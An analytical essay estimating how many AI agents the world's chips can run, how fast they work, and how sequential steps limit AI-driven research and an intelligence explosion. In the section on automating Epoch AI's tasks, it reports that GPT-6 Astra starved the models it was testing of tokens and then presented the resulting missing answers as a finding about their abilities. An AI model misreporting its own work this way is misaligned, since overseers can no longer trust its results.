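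To run as many copies as possible, the company puts the whole model on each chip and fills the remaining memory with the stored results of 440 sessions. Each chip has to read 16 terabytes to write one token for every session. At 720 terabytes a second, each session gets 45 tokens a second. The 1,000 chips together run 440,000 copies.

To get the fastest copies, the company spreads each model over ten chips and gives it only ten sessions. Ten chips can read data ten times as fast as one, and each step now requires reading only 5.3 terabytes, so each session gets about 1,350 tokens a second. The same 1,000 chips now run only 1,000 copies, each 30 times as fast as before, and total output falls from about 20 million tokens a second to 1.35 million. Each token therefore costs about 15 times as much.

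The tradeoff looks much better in the middle of the range. For early 2027, Dean forecast that a leading company would use 4,000 such chips to run 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second. At the slow extreme, the same chips would run 1.76 million copies at 45 tokens a second. Each copy would therefore run five times as fast as at the slow extreme, with only 13 percent less total output. By the end of 2027, with more chips and a smaller model, the forecast rises to 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second, although Dean's summary gives a million copies at 500 words a second.

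These bargains depend on Dean's assumption that chips can exchange data without slowing the model down, which current hardware can't do. The 5-millisecond delay that Epoch AI found would limit a model to 200 steps a second, or about 600 tokens a second with speculative decoding, too slow to reach 1,350. Other hardware could help. Dean lists a Cerebras chip, made from an entire silicon wafer, that has nearly 6,000 times the memory speed of an H100. But it holds only 44 gigabytes and costs $2 million to $3 million, so a 5-terabyte model would need 114 of them, costing at least $228 million.

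Whether to run many slow copies or a few fast ones depends on the work. A company with thousands of separate insurance claims to process would want many slow copies, while one trying to stop a cyberattack in progress might pay 15 times as much per token for a few fast ones.

### A year's programming in 11 days

The best-documented test of speed on a large job is the conversion of Bun, a tool that runs JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes supervising Claude agents that converted 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days. He estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year, which makes the agents about 33 times as fast as that team. The AI bill was about $165,000.

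Most of that gain came from running many agents day and night, and little came from each agent working faster. About 64 agents ran at once. If they all ran for the full 11 days, they worked about 17,000 hours, compared with about 6,000 for three engineers in a year. Each hour of agent time then replaced about a third of an hour of an engineer's time. Even if only half the agents were running on average, an hour of agent time still replaced less than an hour of an engineer's.

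One reason is that the agents checked one another heavily. To fix the roughly 16,000 errors that the Rust compiler found, they worked in groups of four, in which one agent made a correction, two looked for faults in it and one applied their comments. Another reason is that they spent little time writing. Together they wrote 690 million tokens, or 11 tokens a second per agent if all 64 ran throughout. They read more than 100 tokens for each one they wrote, and a single slow file search could freeze the machine's disk for minutes.

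At their peak, the agents wrote 1,300 lines a minute, fast enough to write the million lines of Rust in the final version in 13 hours. The first draft took about two days, and fixing the compiler errors took another 12 hours, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. Most of the last six days went into making the tests pass on Linux, macOS and Windows.

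Sumner has an interest in the result, since he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. Releasing the new code also took longer than merging it. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, notes that by July 27, Bun had gone 11 weeks without a new release, and its bot had 2,475 proposed changes waiting. But Anthropic had been using the Rust version in its own coding product since June 17, about six weeks after the port began. Sumner counts 19 errors that the port introduced, all since fixed, and 128 older bugs that the new version fixes. A conversion by hand would also have needed time for testing and repair, so the 33-fold figure is a fair estimate for the conversion but probably too high for the whole process through release.

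Work at GitHub went more slowly. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026), by the engineer who led the project, describes moving the software that runs GitHub's Copilot agent to more than 800,000 lines of Rust. According to *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026), the project took about 14.5 weeks and $120,000 in tokens, and teammates reviewed the work and wrote some of the connecting code. Toub writes that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents.

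GitHub's agents produced about 8,000 lines a day, compared with 92,000 for Bun's. The two projects differed in both program and method. GitHub converted its program in 128 steps and kept releasing new versions throughout, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). Bun's agents converted everything at once.

### Work done through screens and menus

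Both rewrites suited AI unusually well. The old program specified exactly what the new one should do, and thousands of automatic tests could show whether it did. The work was also entirely in text, which agents can read and write directly.

Many office jobs require clicking through software built for people. An agent doing this takes a screenshot, writes out what to do next, sends one click or keystroke, and waits for the screen to change. Suppose it writes 300 tokens per action at 100 tokens a second, then waits one second for the screen. Each action takes four seconds, whereas a clerk who knows the software might need one. If the clerk needs 30 actions and the agent needs 45 because it makes mistakes, the clerk finishes in 30 seconds and the agent in three minutes.

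The numbers in this example are invented, but agents have tended to need more steps and more time than people on such tasks. A faster model would write more quickly, but it would not reduce the mistaken steps or the waiting. Companies could avoid most of the problem by letting agents send commands directly to the software, so the slowness may be due more to today's office programs than to AI.

Fast work also has to be good enough to use. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met Epoch AI's standard for its employees. A report that takes ten minutes to generate and an hour for an employee to repair takes 70 minutes in total.

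### How to measure the speed advantage

A good test would give the same jobs to single agents and to skilled people, and time each from the assignment until an independent judge accepts the result, including any repairs. The jobs should include operating software through its graphical interface as well as programming. Testing one agent at a time would separate an agent's speed from the effect of running many at once. The Bun port combined the two.

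Researchers could then repeat the test in fast mode. If writing takes up half the model's time on a job, writing 2.5 times as fast would make the whole job only 1.4 times as fast. If jobs ran nearly 2.5 times as fast, writing speed would be the main limit, and faster chips would speed up AI workers' whole jobs too.

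## How many AI workers the available chips can run

AI workers run on chips, so the supply of chips limits the AI workforce just as the supply of people limits the human one. Estimates of how many AI workers the available chips can run range from about 100,000 at one company to the equivalent of 8 billion people worldwide. They differ because they cover different chips and dates, and because some count hours while others count finished work.

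Researchers have mostly used two methods. One divides the tokens that AI companies can supply by the tokens that a worker would use. The other multiplies the number of chips by the number of sessions each chip can run at once.

### Dividing tokens by what a worker uses

In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) applied the first method for Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the AI industry. They estimated OpenAI's daily supply of tokens from its chips and, separately, from usage figures. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for inference, enough for about 10^25 arithmetic operations a day. GPT-5, its main model at the time, needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so the chips could produce very roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. The estimate from usage was similar. ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages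 a day, at 4,000 tokens each, and software built on OpenAI's models added about another 25%, for a total of 20 trillion. Denain and colleagues settled on 19 trillion tokens a day.

A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by that figure gives 80 million workers. At Dean's faster rate of 10 words a second, the answer would be 50 million.

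AI models often need more tokens than that for a day's work. On programming tasks from the nonprofit evaluator METR that take people an hour, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens. Eight hours of such tasks would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, which lowers the count to between 2.4 million and 24 million workers. Combining the two approaches, Epoch AI reached a median of 7 million, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The interval is wide partly because the number of tokens needed for a day's work depends on the job. For example, GPT-5 can translate a document with far fewer tokens than a human translator's thoughts would fill.

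An older approach divides a company's computing power by that of a human brain. If a brain performs 10^15 operations a second, OpenAI's inference chips could run only about 100,000 workers. At 10^18, the top of the range Restrepo considers, they could run about 100. Measuring the tokens a model uses on real tasks is more informative, because AI models don't do their work the way a brain does.

### Multiplying chips by sessions

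Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, used the second method to estimate how many sessions could run on the AI chips made from 2025 through 2027. They started with high-bandwidth memory because shortages of it limit how many AI chips the industry can make. This fast memory sits beside the processor and holds the model's parameters and each session's stored results.

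Li and Bye converted projected memory shipments into the equivalent number of Nvidia GB300 chips, each of which carries 288 gigabytes. They then multiplied that number by the sessions each chip could run. For leading models, this gives 30 million to 170 million sessions at once, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, so a session that runs nonstop supplies as many hours as 4.2 employees. Leading models could supply the weekly hours of about 140 million to 700 million full-time employees, compared with roughly 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model, the same chips could run 1.9 billion sessions, supplying as many hours as 8 billion full-time workers, or about one for every person alive.

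The number of sessions per chip accounts for the difference between the two models. Artificial Analysis measures it with a benchmark, replaying recorded coding-agent jobs and counting how many can run at once without falling below set speeds. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that one GB300 ran 57.5 sessions of DeepSeek V4 Pro in results published by Nvidia. At that rate, 1.9 billion sessions would take about 33 million chips. Stewart puts the total for Claude Fable 5, a predecessor of Fable 5.2, at 30 million to 60 million sessions, so each of those 33 million chips would run about one or two.

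Memory can matter more than its share of a chip's cost suggests. The GB300 has 50 percent more memory than the otherwise similar GB200. In SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar*, the extra memory made room for an arrangement of DeepSeek V4 Pro that didn't fit on the GB200, and each GB300 generated up to 2.83 times as many tokens. At its best, one GB300 served about 230 users at 27 tokens a second each, four times the number of agent sessions in Nvidia's test. But each user sent only 8,000 tokens of input, and agents usually have much more text to keep in memory.

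Ordinary processors (CPUs) could also run short, because agents need them as well as AI chips to run programs, search files and start other agents. A data center for chatbots needed one CPU for every four to eight AI chips, but Quartz (2026) reports that AMD, which sells both, sees the ratio moving toward one to one for agent work.

Li and Bye's total is an upper limit because it assumes every chip runs agents day and night. AI companies also need chips for training and experiments. Denain and colleagues estimated that OpenAI used only about 44 percent of its compute for inference in 2025, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to leading models. Some chips will also sit idle until data centers are finished. In a separate calculation of revenue, Li and Bye assume that only 20 percent of the compute serves paying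 customers. Agents running on that share of the chips would work as many hours as 28 million to 140 million employees.

### Why 7 million became hundreds of millions

The 2025 and 2026 estimates differ mostly because they cover different chips. The first covers one company's inference chips in 2025, while the second covers three years of worldwide production. If inference capacity grows 3.4-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimated in May 2026, 7 million workers in October 2025 would become about 110 million by the end of 2027, even without adding other companies' chips.

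The remaining difference comes from what counts as a worker. Suppose a session writes 35 tokens a second without stopping, or about 3 million a day. The table shows how many full-time workers that session equals under each definition.

| What equals one day's work by a person | Workers per nonstop session | Workers from 19 trillion tokens a day |
|---|---|---|
| 240,000 tokens (human thinking speed) | 12.6 | 80 million |
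| 800,000 tokens (programming tasks, low estimate) | 3.8 | 24 million |
| 8 million tokens (programming tasks, high estimate) | 0.4 | 2.4 million |
| Hours on the clock | 4.2 | |

With the same chips and model, the count can vary about 30-fold depending on how an AI worker is defined. Counting hours gives a figure near the middle of that range.

The length of the input matters just as much. In the May article, Epoch AI estimated that the GB200 and GB300 chips installed by the end of 2025, about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power, could generate 500 million to 20 billion tokens a second with a model like Kimi K2.6. At 35 tokens a second per session, they could run 14 million sessions if every request had 128,000 tokens of input, or 570 million if every request had 8,000. A programmer's agent with a large project in its input would therefore use as much chip capacity as about 40 agents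 that answer short questions.

Forecasts for a single company can reach similar totals by assuming much faster copies. The million copies that Dean forecast for the end of 2027 would use only 6 percent of a leading company's compute. Running at 50 times human thinking speed, they would do as much thinking as 50 million people who never slept, or 210 million full-time workers. *Counting AGIs* quotes an earlier calculation that about 300,000 copies of GPT-4 could run in parallel, each writing 10 words a second.

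### Hours and finished work

None of these totals measures how much useful work the agents would finish. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimated that all the world's compute could run only 6.8 million digital employees, but that they would write as much code and as many documents as 68 million to 680 million people, because AI writes 10 to 100 times as fast. The post also estimated that an agent is no faster than a person at using office software with menus and buttons. On OSWorld, a test of such work, the best agent then available completed as many tasks as people did, but agents needed 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps.

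If all the agents that converted Bun to Rust ran the whole time, each hour an agent ran replaced about a third of an hour of an engineer's work. At that rate, agents running for as many hours as 140 million to 700 million employees work would do the work of about 50 million to 250 million employees. But few jobs suit AI as well as that conversion did, so the rate is probably too high for most jobs.

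Models have done worse in tests on less tidy work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave six models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the same standards as employees' work. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens to finish, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a finding about the models' abilities.

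An agent that scores 65 percent may have met the easier requirements and missed the ones that take an employee most of the time, so it may have done less than two-thirds of the job. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised all of these submissions. The newer models Hong tested in November, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, did not meet the standard either.

As long as people have to repair the agents' work, the number of people limits how much gets finished. If an employee needs 15 minutes to repair work that would have taken an hour to do from scratch, they can finish at most four times as much as before. Adding agents beyond that point only increases the amount of work waiting to be repaired.

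This limit can disappear suddenly for a particular task. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Once a model is reliable enough at a task that nobody needs to check each result, companies can do as much of it as their chips allow, so the amount of finished work could jump without any new chips. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites Fable 5.2's large gain on the Remote Labor Index, a test of real freelance projects, as evidence that it can complete work that earlier models couldn't.

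Epoch AI's test covers one small research organization, whose work requires more judgment than bookkeeping or processing insurance claims. The test is good evidence that hours overstate finished work today, but it can't establish a conversion rate between the two for the whole economy.

### How fast supply is growing

The human workforce grows by about 1 percent a year, while every measure of AI capacity grows at least twofold.

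| Measure | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold |
| Total AI computing power, since 2022 | 3.3-fold |
| Inference capacity, May 2026 estimate | 3.4-fold |
| Capacity for agent work, latest year | 4.6-fold |
| Tokens processed by all providers | about 10-fold |
| Work of a fixed quality that a dollar buys, last three years | about 13-fold |

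In May, Epoch AI found that the chips' computing power was growing 3.4-fold a year and the speed of their memory 4.1-fold. Over the long run, the slower of the two limits growth in inference capacity, so Epoch AI put that growth at 3.4-fold a year. At that rate, the number of sessions the chips can run doubles about every seven months.

Six months later, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) found faster growth for agent work, 4.6-fold over a year in which computing power rose only 2.6-fold. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced the measure that month, and it takes account of memory and the links between chips as well as computing power. Nvidia's results show how much these can matter, since the GB300 runs about 41 times as many sessions of DeepSeek V4 Pro per chip as the older H200, which ran 1.4. A company can't expect another 41-fold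 gain from every new chip, and a year is a short period, so the 4.6-fold figure is better evidence about 2026 than about the next decade.

Growth in the computing power that chip sales add each quarter has slowed from about sixfold a year in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Total computing power has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth of the total will slow toward that rate. The AI workforce would then depend more on better chips and software.

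### Whether better models mean fewer workers

Software is improving quickly. Stewart reports that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter over the past three years, or about 13-fold a year, four times as fast as the price of DNA sequencing fell. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that prices fell by different amounts for different tasks, though by more than tenfold in all between April 2023 and March 2025.

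Those prices reflect both cheaper chips and better software, so combining them with the growth in capacity would count the improvement in chips twice. Using the growth in spending instead avoids this. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If profit margins stay the same and each dollar buys 13 times as much work of a given quality each year, the number of AI workers at that quality could grow about 40- to 50-fold a year.

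But most companies want better models than last year's, and a better model can need more compute per session. If compute per session tripled every year, the number of sessions would barely grow even if capacity grew 3.4-fold a year. Claude Fable 5 appears to need 30 to 60 times as much hardware per session as DeepSeek V4 Pro. Agents are also taking on longer jobs, so each chip can run fewer sessions.

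But the best models have not become steadily more expensive with each version. Fable 5.2 is more capable than Fable 5.1, costs considerably less per token and writes up to 30 percent faster. The price cut doesn't prove that the new model needs less compute, because Anthropic may have accepted a lower profit margin.

A smaller workforce of better models can also finish more work. Suppose a cheap model costs $1 per attempt and gets one job in ten right, while a better one costs $10 and nearly always succeeds. If having a person check each attempt costs $5, each acceptable job costs about $60 with the cheap model and $15 with the better one. The better model might use ten times as much compute per attempt, but it needs only about a tenth as many checks per acceptable job.

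Companies would use a mixture of models. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic advises customers to use Opus 5.5 for most tasks, smaller models for simple work and Fable 5.2 for the hardest technical projects. The most realistic total for the chips made through 2027 is therefore between the 30 million sessions of an expensive model and the 1.9 billion of a cheap one.

### Whether there is demand for so many

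In May, Epoch AI expected a shortage of compute. The number of tokens processed by Google and other providers was growing about tenfold a year, almost three times as fast as capacity. Programmers were the heaviest users. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which Epoch AI converts to about a million output tokens per employee per day. Some engineers at Apple could spend $300 a day on tokens. If every programmer who used AI daily used it as heavily as employees at those two companies, they would need 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second. The GB200 and GB300 chips installed at the time could generate 500 million a second when requests were very long.

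Demand has kept rising since then. Spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers, valued at public prices, has recently been doubling about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

However, token counts exaggerate how much more work people want done. On OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, agents accounted for 7.3 trillion tokens and people for 1.4 trillion (Downing 2026, *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*). Most of the agents' tokens came from rereading text that the model had already processed. In a benchmark built from coding jobs, more than 95 percent of the input was reread text (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra 2026, *AgentX*). Rereading stored text takes little new computation but keeps memory occupied. A customer who switches from a chatbot to an agent may therefore use many times more tokens to get only somewhat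 more done.

Revenue is a better guide to demand, because it reflects what customers think the work is worth. Li and Bye calculate that if a fifth of the chips served customers at current prices, AI companies would earn $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year, or $26,000 to $53,000 for every knowledge worker in the United States. The leading companies' revenue has been growing fivefold a year. At that rate, it would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027, which at current prices would pay for 4 to 8 percent of the chips' total capacity.

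Prices would probably fall before companies left so many chips idle. Revenue has grown fivefold a year while the price of a given quality fell 13-fold, so customers have responded to lower prices by buying much more. If this continues, customers will use cheaper AI workers for jobs that aren't worth today's prices. It may not continue for the most expensive models. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), a report on a benchmark for valuable technical work, says that Fable 5.2 already costs too much to be worth using for many tasks.

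A chip shortage in 2026 could be followed by a glut in 2027, because chips ordered during the shortage arrive later. If customers still have to correct most of what agents produce, they will run out of people to make the corrections well before they run out of chips. Demand for hundreds of millions of AI workers therefore depends on how many kinds of work the models can finish without help.

### Measurements that would narrow the range

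The chip supply is the most certain part of the calculation. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* tracks shipments using company accounts and analysts' estimates. The number of sessions per chip is much less certain, and this uncertainty accounts for most of the nearly sixfold range for leading models, from 30 million to 170 million. The companies that own those models could resolve it by running Artificial Analysis' benchmark on them and publishing the results, along with how much text a typical job keeps in memory.

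They could also publish the share of compute that goes to inference and how many hours a day the chips are busy. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* already gives an outside estimate of how the leading developers divide their compute among research, training and inference.

To convert hours into finished work, economists would need records from employers. For a broad sample of jobs, employers would need to log how much compute the agent used, whether someone accepted the result and how many minutes it took to fix. With a year of such records, economists could estimate how many finished jobs a chip produces and whether that number rises or falls when employers switch to a better model.

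## Work whose steps must follow one another

Hundreds of millions of AI workers would do little to speed up a job in which each step needs the result of the one before. Computer designers ran into this problem long ago. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl argued that the part of a program that has to run in order limits what a computer can gain from extra processors. If N processors can share a fraction p of the work, then

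speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

As N grows, p/N shrinks toward zero and the speedup approaches 1/(1 − p). If 5 percent of a job has to run in order, no number of processors can make it more than 20 times as fast. This example comes from *The 20x Ceiling*, a post on the blog *just a tourist*.

### Why speed helps where copies don't

Amdahl's formula treats everything that has to happen in order alike. For AI workers it matters whether the delay comes from thinking, which a faster worker can shorten, or from the outside world. Separating the two gives

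time = W + S/v + P/(vN)

where W is time spent waiting on the outside world, S is thinking that must happen in order, P is thinking that workers can divide among themselves, v is their speed relative to a person and N is their number.

Suppose a project would take one person 1,000 days: 100 days of waiting for deliveries and test results, 300 days of thinking that must be done in sequence, and 600 days of thinking that could be divided among several workers.

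| Workers | Speed | Waiting | Ordered thinking | Divisible thinking | Total days | Times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 300 | 600 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 300 | 6 | 406 | 2.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 100 | 300 | under 0.001 | 400 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 30 | 60 | 190 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 10 | 100 | 30 | 0.6 | 131 | 7.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 3 | 0.06 | 103 | 9.7 |

One worker who thinks ten times as fast as a person finishes the project in less than half the time that a million workers need at human speed, because adding workers shortens only the thinking that can be divided among them. With 100 workers at ten times human speed, doubling their number saves about seven hours, doubling their speed saves 15 days, and halving the waiting saves 50 days. The waiting alone takes 100 days, so more copies and faster thinking can never speed up the project more than tenfold. Since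 fast copies cost more per token, a company would do best to use them for the thinking that must be done in order and give the rest to slower, cheaper copies.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century of progress in a decade, which is a tenfold speedup. A research project can't go ten times as fast if it spends more than a tenth of its time on waiting that nobody can shorten.

Some AI research already consists mostly of waiting. In *Athanor* (2026), agents spent four days running experiments on how to improve AI models after their main training. They reasoned for 3.6 percent of their session time and waited for jobs to finish for 87 percent of it. Instant reasoning would have shortened their sessions by less than 4 percent.

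The formula overstates the speedup in one respect, because it assumes that workers can share a job without spending time on communication. It can also understate how useful copies are, because it assumes that the project stays the same size. Sun and Ni (1992), in *Scalable problems and memory bounded speedup*, studied both this kind of speedup and one in which the time stays fixed and the job grows. In the example, 100 workers at ten times human speed would need 130 days for the waiting and the ordered thinking. If they had the full 1,000 days, they could spend the other 870 on divisible work and do 1,450 times as much of it as the original project required. A drug company in this position could examine far more candidate molecules, but it still couldn't bring any one drug to patients more than ten times sooner.

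### A ceiling on how many researchers can help

Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, extends the argument from single projects to research as a whole in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He points out that a factory owner who doubles every input can at least make the same products twice, but a second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing, because two copies of a blueprint are no more useful than one. More researchers speed up progress only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

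Growth models partly account for sequential work through the exponent λ, the return to adding researchers. At λ = 0.75, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by 68 percent instead of 100. But the models apply the same 68 percent to every doubling, so enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. According to *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, most of the well-known work on automated research uses models of this semi-endogenous family, including Davidson's 2021 report and the review with Korinek.

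Trammell finds the assumption implausible and gives the example of doubling productivity at a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, make them and test them, probably over several rounds. Yet if an ordinary team would need ten years, a model with λ at 0.75 implies that a team 42 million times as large could do it in ten minutes.

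Trammell argues that even with a vast number of chips, a company could not run every possible AI experiment at once and keep the best result, because there are too many possibilities. If each parameter of a 10-trillion-parameter model could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models. A device that stored them all with today's technology would be so big that light could not have crossed it in the history of the universe. Researchers therefore have to choose what to try, and they choose better after seeing earlier results. Some of the calculations within each training run also depend on earlier ones. More chips allow more runs at the same time, but only faster chips or better methods shorten a single run.

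### Three ways an intelligence explosion could go

Trammell's remedy is to add another quantity to the models, the amount of research effort that current tools allow people and AI workers to divide, coordinate and recombine. Effective research effort is then the smaller of that amount and the effort available. He calls these tools parallelization technology. His examples are software that coordinates teams of AI agents, which Anthropic has developed, and a simulator accurate enough for the factory's engineers to test many changes at once. He thinks these tools have usually improved fast enough that a shortage of researchers limited research more than the tools did. Automation could reverse that by increasing the number of researchers much faster than the tools improve.

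The outcome depends on how quickly the ceiling rises. If it rises at least as fast as research effort, an intelligence explosion happens as the older models predict. If it rises more slowly than research effort but faster than the technology itself, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If it rises only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate once, but growth does not keep accelerating.

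Ord's equation for AI software can illustrate these cases. In it, efficiency A grows at a rate proportional to A^(λ−β). If there are more AI researchers than current tools can use, and the usable number rises in proportion to A^z, the growth rate is instead proportional to A^(λz−β). The table shows how growth changes when efficiency rises sixteenfold, with λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5.

| z | Growth rate compared with before | Result |
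|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | Explosion as in the older models |
| 0.8 | 1.3 times | Slower explosion |
| 2/3 | The same | Steady exponential growth |
| 0.5 | 0.7 times | Growth slows down |

These values of z are only examples. Trammell doesn't estimate how fast the ceiling rises, and he writes that researchers have barely studied the question. He still thinks automating research will probably produce an explosion, but he objects to the usual evidence for one, which compares how fast AI software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown. That comparison can rule out an explosion, but it can't establish that one will happen, or when, without a measurement of the ceiling.

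Trammell also gives reasons why the ceiling might not matter for some time. New AI researchers can start with the same parameters and background information, and can share code and records without years of training, so switching from human to AI researchers could raise the ceiling a great deal at once. AI researchers may also become better at choosing what to work on, which would speed up progress without adding researchers. But he expects a fast-growing population of AI researchers to reach even a much higher ceiling eventually, and he notes that raising it further also takes research, which has the same limits.

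*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, including Trammell, 2026) doesn't assume that λ and β stay constant. Progress in its models can therefore accelerate for a while and then slow down as some part of the research falls behind, a pattern the paper calls a growth spurt.

### How long each round takes

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation, so that a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The estimate leaves out limits on compute, data and time. It also uses an average λ of 1.40, at which doubling the researchers would speed up progress 2.6-fold. Growth theorists usually treat 1 as the maximum, and forecasts can depend heavily on that ceiling, so 1.40 is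 a weak basis for predicting what millions of AI researchers would do. Chan and colleagues accept that such models may fail for very large numbers of researchers, partly because economists have tested them only against growth of a few percent a year.

Chan and colleagues consider training runs the most important process that takes a fixed amount of time. A run for a leading model can last three months or more, and at ten times today's pace, three months would bring what now takes two and a half years. Progress could hardly stay that fast if every advance had to wait for a new run. AI companies might improve a model repeatedly after its main training, or find methods that reach the same ability with a shorter run, but the researchers don't know how far either approach could go.

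Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models how such a delay limits the feedback. The model has a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic, which measures how much further improvement each improvement leads to once it is part of a new AI system. If the number is 2 and each round of development takes six months, the extra progress from an early improvement can at most double every six months, or quadruple in a year. More research effort can bring growth closer to that limit but not past it. Cutting the round to three months would raise the limit to sixteenfold a year. Nobody has measured the reproduction number, and the six months are Burtsev's assumption, but the result adds to Ord's point that progress can become infinitely fast only if the time between one AI system and the next shrinks toward zero.

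### Changing the order of the work

AI workers could help reduce the amount of work that has to be done in order. A person investigating a question usually looks up one thing at a time, even though many of the searches don't depend on one another. *W&D* describes research agents that send several searches or other commands in a single step. This improved their results on three tests while cutting the number of steps, the cost and the time. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, GPT-5 at medium effort got 62.2 percent right this way, compared with the 54.9 percent that OpenAI had reported for high effort. The agents did better still when they searched widely at first and narrowed down later.

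In the 1,000-day project, suppose AI workers found a way to divide among themselves 200 of the 300 days of ordered thinking. A hundred workers at human speed would then finish in 208 days instead of 406. Even if the new method turned those 200 days of work into 1,000, they would finish in 216. Such a wasteful method makes little sense when each worker needs a salary, but it becomes attractive when copies are cheap.

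One wasteful way to speed up such work is to start the next step before the current one has finished. A team could prepare for each possible result, then keep the work that fits and discard the rest, much as speculative decoding guesses the next tokens. But if each step can end in ten ways, working three steps ahead takes about a thousand workers, and six steps ahead takes about a million. This method works best when the next result is easy to predict, which is seldom true of the most important steps in research.

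Today's agents also waste time by running work in a poor order. *ComputeWise* (2026) tested models from leading AI companies on research tasks that used recorded experiments, where an eight-hour job still took eight hours to return its result. One run in four took at least twice as long as a careful schedule would have, and one in fourteen took more than four times as long. A fix removed over 80 percent of the extra time across five models, so part of the waiting in current AI research is avoidable.

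Simulation can replace waiting on the outside world with computation. If a simulator cut the waiting in the example from 100 days to 20, workers at ten times human speed would finish in 51 days instead of 131. The maximum speedup, measured against the original 1,000 days, would rise from tenfold to fiftyfold. But engineers need real measurements to build and check a simulator, so simulation may help little on the first project in a new field and much more on later ones.

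Trying several approaches at once can also save time. Suppose each approach takes 100 days to test and has a one in five chance of working. Testing them one after another takes an average of 500 days to find one that works, while testing 20 at once gives a 99 percent chance of finding one within 100 days. This calculation assumes that the approaches succeed or fail independently, which is doubtful if copies of one model chose them all. Testing them all at once also gives up the chance to learn from each failure before the next attempt.

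The method works with physical equipment too. In *ENPIRE* (2026), each AI agent had its own robot and tested its own idea for training that robot, and the agents copied successful methods from one another. Adding more pairs of agents and robots greatly reduced the time needed to find one that worked reliably. The agents still had to wait for their robots, but many could wait at the same time.

These methods support Trammell's view that the ceiling can rise. They are weaker evidence that it can rise as fast as the number of AI workers, because most of the gains come from removing waste or from easily divided work, and each of these gains can be made only once per task.

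### An experiment with growing teams

Trammell proposes measuring the limit on parallel work directly. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem and measure each group's progress over a fixed period. At some size, additional agents would mostly repeat one another's work or spend their time coordinating. Repeating the experiment with better coordination tools would show how much that size changes. Every group has to start from the same place, because problems get harder as a group keeps working, and the resulting slowdown would look like a limit on parallel work.

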